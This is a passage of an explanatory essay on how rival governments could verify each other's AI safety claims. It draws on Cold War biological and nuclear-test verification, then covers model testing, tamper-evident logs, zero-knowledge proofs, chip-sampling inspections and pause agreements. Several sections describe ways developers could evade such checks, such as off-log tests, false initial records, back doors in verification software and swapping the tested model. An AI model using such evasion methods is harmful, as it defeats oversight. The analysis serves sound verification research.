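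American intelligence may have made this worse. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that double agents passed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. The effect of these reports is uncertain, because the Soviet programme had supporters of its own. If Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining a true claim that another part wanted Moscow to believe.

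The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an organisation called Biopreparat that also made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Outside researchers could map where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they found that the locations formed a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

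Visits did not resolve the suspicions. In 1991 British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites and reported a steel chamber with marks that looked like they came from explosive tests. Their hosts said workmen had made the marks while fitting a door. That December, Alibek joined a Soviet visit to American sites. He wrote that the visit convinced him there was no American programme, but that military officials wanted the opposite reported.

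In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. They visited non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. But they never settled the rules for military laboratories, the sites that mattered most, and the process lapsed within a few years.

### Nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The Americans were estimating the size of Soviet tests from how much they shook the ground thousands of kilometres away.

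The difficulty was that different rocks carry the shock differently. Seismologists estimate a test's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*. Commonly used formulas for the two main test sites are

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A test at the 150-kiloton limit in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, and would wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. American experts knew they had to correct for the difference in rock between the two sites but disagreed about how much.

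In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near each country's nuclear test site. American scientists set up the first ones in Kazakhstan that July, and stations near the Nevada site followed. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the instruments had no Soviet explosions to detect, but they measured how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The project also showed that Moscow would let Americans bring monitoring equipment close to a secret site.

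The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured one nuclear test at the other's site from close by. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with helping to advance arms-control agreements. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking compliance.

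Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev helped, but they can't explain the whole difference, because the biological programme continued while he was in power. The same government opened one secret site to American instruments while hiding others. Perhaps it was open about testing because it had little to hide there. A laboratory that is open about one model may likewise be hiding something about another.

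### What an inspector could learn

The two claims differed first in dual use, meaning the same equipment or knowledge can serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccine can also grow anthrax. But few other events resemble a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion, though an earthquake or a large quarry blast can look similar on a distant instrument until an expert examines the signal.

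They also differed in visibility. A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries within minutes. A biological laboratory may leave no trace outside its walls unless something goes wrong, as it did at Sverdlovsk. (Visibility has limits for nuclear tests too. A very small one, or one set off in a large cavity that muffles it, is harder to detect.)

Finally, monitoring explosions and inspecting biological laboratories revealed different things. A seismic record gives the time, place and approximate size of an explosion, which was most of what the treaty was about, but reveals little about the weapon's design. An inspector could see everything in a biological laboratory and still not know what the staff had used a clean tank for the month before. The same visit might reveal a drug company's commercial secrets.

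The right instrument can sometimes overcome the problem of dual use. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart in their canisters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the solution, a detector that let inspectors identify a missile by the neutrons it gave off, without opening it. The paper finds no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

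AI claims vary a good deal on the same three tests:

| Claim | Does forbidden activity look different from permitted activity? | Can outsiders see it? | What could an inspector settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named open-weight model refuses dangerous requests | Yes, it answers or refuses | Yes, they can download the model | How that version behaves under test |
| A named closed model refuses them | Yes | Only through the developer's service | The same, if the developer gives access |
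| Nobody is training a model above a stated size | Partly, because the same chips also serve customers | They can see the data centre but not what it is computing | Much of it, with records and access to chips |
| Nobody is researching a banned technique | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Little, without reading researchers' work |
| A company will pause if a future model is dangerous | There is nothing to compare yet | No | Only whether the company has a procedure |

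An open-weight model's refusals are closest to the seismic case, and secret research is closest to the biological one. Officials can agree about a test score and still distrust each other because the claims they care about most, such as a promise to pause, are near the bottom of the table.

### Tests by outsiders

Third-party tests, such as CAISI's tests of downloaded Chinese models, are the simplest way to check a claim about how a model behaves. They can confirm that a specific version refused, say, 95 of 100 dangerous requests.

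An outsider may need special access to test a closed model properly, and could then learn how capable the model is without its safeguards. The developer could also learn from the test questions, which is a problem if the questions describe how to grow a pathogen.

One solution is to run the test in a sealed computing environment that hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that such an environment can keep the test data private. The demonstrations do not show that two hostile governments would both trust the machine it runs on.

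### Tamper-evident records

A developer can also keep records that nobody can alter without being noticed. Dong, who wants proof instead of promises, suggests recording which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

The usual technique relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes one letter of the file, the hash changes too, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. Suppose a laboratory records a safety test every day, and each day's record includes the hash of the day before. On Friday it publishes that day's hash. If it later deletes a bad result from Tuesday, the records from Wednesday on no longer match.

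Tamper-evident records could confirm that a laboratory ran a test before a release and did not edit the result afterwards. They reveal almost nothing until there is a dispute, when the laboratory has to show the original entries. Web browsers already depend on public logs of this kind to catch forged security certificates, but using them to check a rival's AI is still only a proposal.

The weakness is at the start of the chain, where a laboratory can record a false result that is then preserved unchanged. It could also run tests likely to embarrass it on a computer that keeps no log.

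### Proof that a stated test was run

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them why. A laboratory would first publish a hash of its model's weights, which commits the laboratory to that model without revealing it. It would then run an agreed test and produce a proof that this model gave the reported answers. A foreign official could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

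Such a proof could confirm that a score is real and belongs to the model with the published hash. In principle, the official learns the result but nothing about the weights. The laboratory still has to show that it gives customers the same model, for instance by producing similar proofs for a random sample of ordinary answers.

Researchers have made zero-knowledge proofs work for AI models on a modest scale. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove in under 15 minutes that one run of a model with 13 billion parameters had been computed correctly. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine, even if each answer needed only one run, and the most capable models are many times larger. No rival governments have used the method to check each other's models.

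A proof also can't improve a bad test. It would only give the official mathematical certainty about a misleading score.

### Counting computing power

Some claims are about what a country is building, not how a finished model behaves. Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start by counting chips.

By a standard estimate, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would finish in about three months. A country with only 3,000 chips would need two and a half years. An official who trusted the chip count could therefore believe the country's claim that it would not produce such a model this year, even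 if the official distrusted its intentions.

Chips that train models can also run them for customers, so inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that they came from a permitted training run. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips to cheat throughout, a random check of 300 chips would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one of them. If it used 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

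Inspecting a rival's chips could confirm that it is keeping to a limit on the size of training runs, but it would also reveal where the chips are, how many there are and perhaps how the rival protects them. Satellites can already detect large data centres, but chip inspections are only a proposal. Bucknall and colleagues say that the verification methods are at an early stage, and that hardware checks would have to survive physical tampering or have a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments.

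Counting chips also misses progress that needs few of them. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 3,000 chips can do the work of 30,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how governments could check a ban on research itself. It envisages a technical body whose inspectors monitor compliance, perhaps with staff from several signatory countries. But ideas are much harder to observe than data centres, and inspectors who read a rival's research to check that it is permitted might take the most useful ideas back to their own countries.

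### How long a check stays useful

Detecting a breach helps only if there is time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI development in which one country might secretly continue. In the model, the agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

The length of the response window depends on computing power, which keeps growing during the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project would need 12 months to reach the level at which everyone stopped, and that available computing power doubles every year. The same project would take six months after one year of the pause and three months after two years. If the other country needs four months to discover the cheating and respond, an arrangement that was safe when the leaders signed it would be unsafe two years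 later, even if nobody had cheated yet and the inspectors were still just as good.

In one of Gan's examples, the two countries can keep cooperating for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the assumptions and is not a forecast. More encouragingly, Gan finds that a leader that pauses keeps its lead for longer than the size of the lead suggests, because a follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. An agreement might last longer if it also limited the growth in computing power, or if inspections became more frequent as the window shrank.

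Governments would first have to want such inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that many countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they firmly believed in the danger of nuclear war. The paper assumes that governments willing to negotiate an AI agreement would be similarly convinced, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction. But the signatures show only what those scientists and executives thought, and a year later Chinese officials in Geneva still treated runaway AI as almost theoretical.

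### Research that rivals could share

Rivals may find it easier to work together on ways of checking safety claims than to submit to the checks. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether working with a rival on four areas of safety research would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

They judged shared protocols and research on verification methods to carry less risk. Verification methods usually confirm a claim a developer has already made rather than discover something new. Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing still needs such a definition. Protocols also carry risks, since governments and companies often try to write international standards that suit themselves.

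Shared infrastructure and evaluations appeared harder. A jointly owned computing cluster could train a dangerous model as well as a safe one. Tests for a model's dangerous abilities include methods for drawing out its best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some products.

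MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to compare the best ways to test whether models help with biological or chemical weapons, as Americans and Soviets once worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. But Bucknall and colleagues consider weapons tests among the more sensitive things to share. The two countries could begin by sharing how to run a reliable test and how to stop developers from training on the questions, without sharing the questions themselves.

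A leading country may share safety technology with a rival out of self-interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the same might be true of methods for stopping an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval.

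Scientists from both countries have agreed on similar topics. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came out of a meeting of about 100 researchers and officials, including some from American and Chinese institutions. It sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also named areas, including verification, where competitors could gain from working together, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. It does not bind any government, but it gives officials a list that Chinese and American scientists helped write.

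Joint testing by national institutes has so far happened mostly between friendly governments. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A few of them ran a pilot test of an American open-weight model to see whether different institutes would get the same results from the same questions. Further exercises covered other languages and AI agents. China was not a member and did not take part.

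These exercises are useful practice because they showed how much small differences in method can change a score. Allies can assume that a surprising result is an honest mistake, but Chinese and American testers would be more likely to suspect manipulation, so they would have to agree on a method before starting a joint exercise.

### Exposed secrets and false assurance

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to detect cheating often reveal enough to help an attacker. If less intrusive inspections would miss the cheating, the two sides may have no acceptable agreement, even when both would prefer one.

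An inspector who enters a data centre to count AI chips could easily also see its equipment, vulnerabilities and security systems. A rival that helps design the checking software could hide a back door in it and later cheat while appearing to comply.

The main way to limit what inspectors learn is to decide in advance what they can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that some checks on AI chips could work without knowing the details of the hardware. They also suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw, to guard against back doors. These measures reduce what a rival can learn, but governments can still abandon them. The United States left the Open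 Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

The opposite danger is that a check reveals too little and officials trust it too much. Suppose an official sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival is breaking an agreement, and inspections catch 60 per cent of violations. A clean report roughly halves that chance, to about 15 per cent (0.12 divided by 0.82). An official who treats the report as proof and stops watching may be worse off than with no inspection.

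Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and reported that none had been diverted. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly pursuing a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. The agency's members responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that let inspectors request access to places a country had not declared.

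Dong argues that checks on AI must be continuous, independent and jointly designed, because models are opaque and developers update them quickly. Continuous checks would catch a developer that tests one version and releases another, but they would miss a model that a laboratory never declared. Outside auditors who see only the systems a company shows them are in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq.
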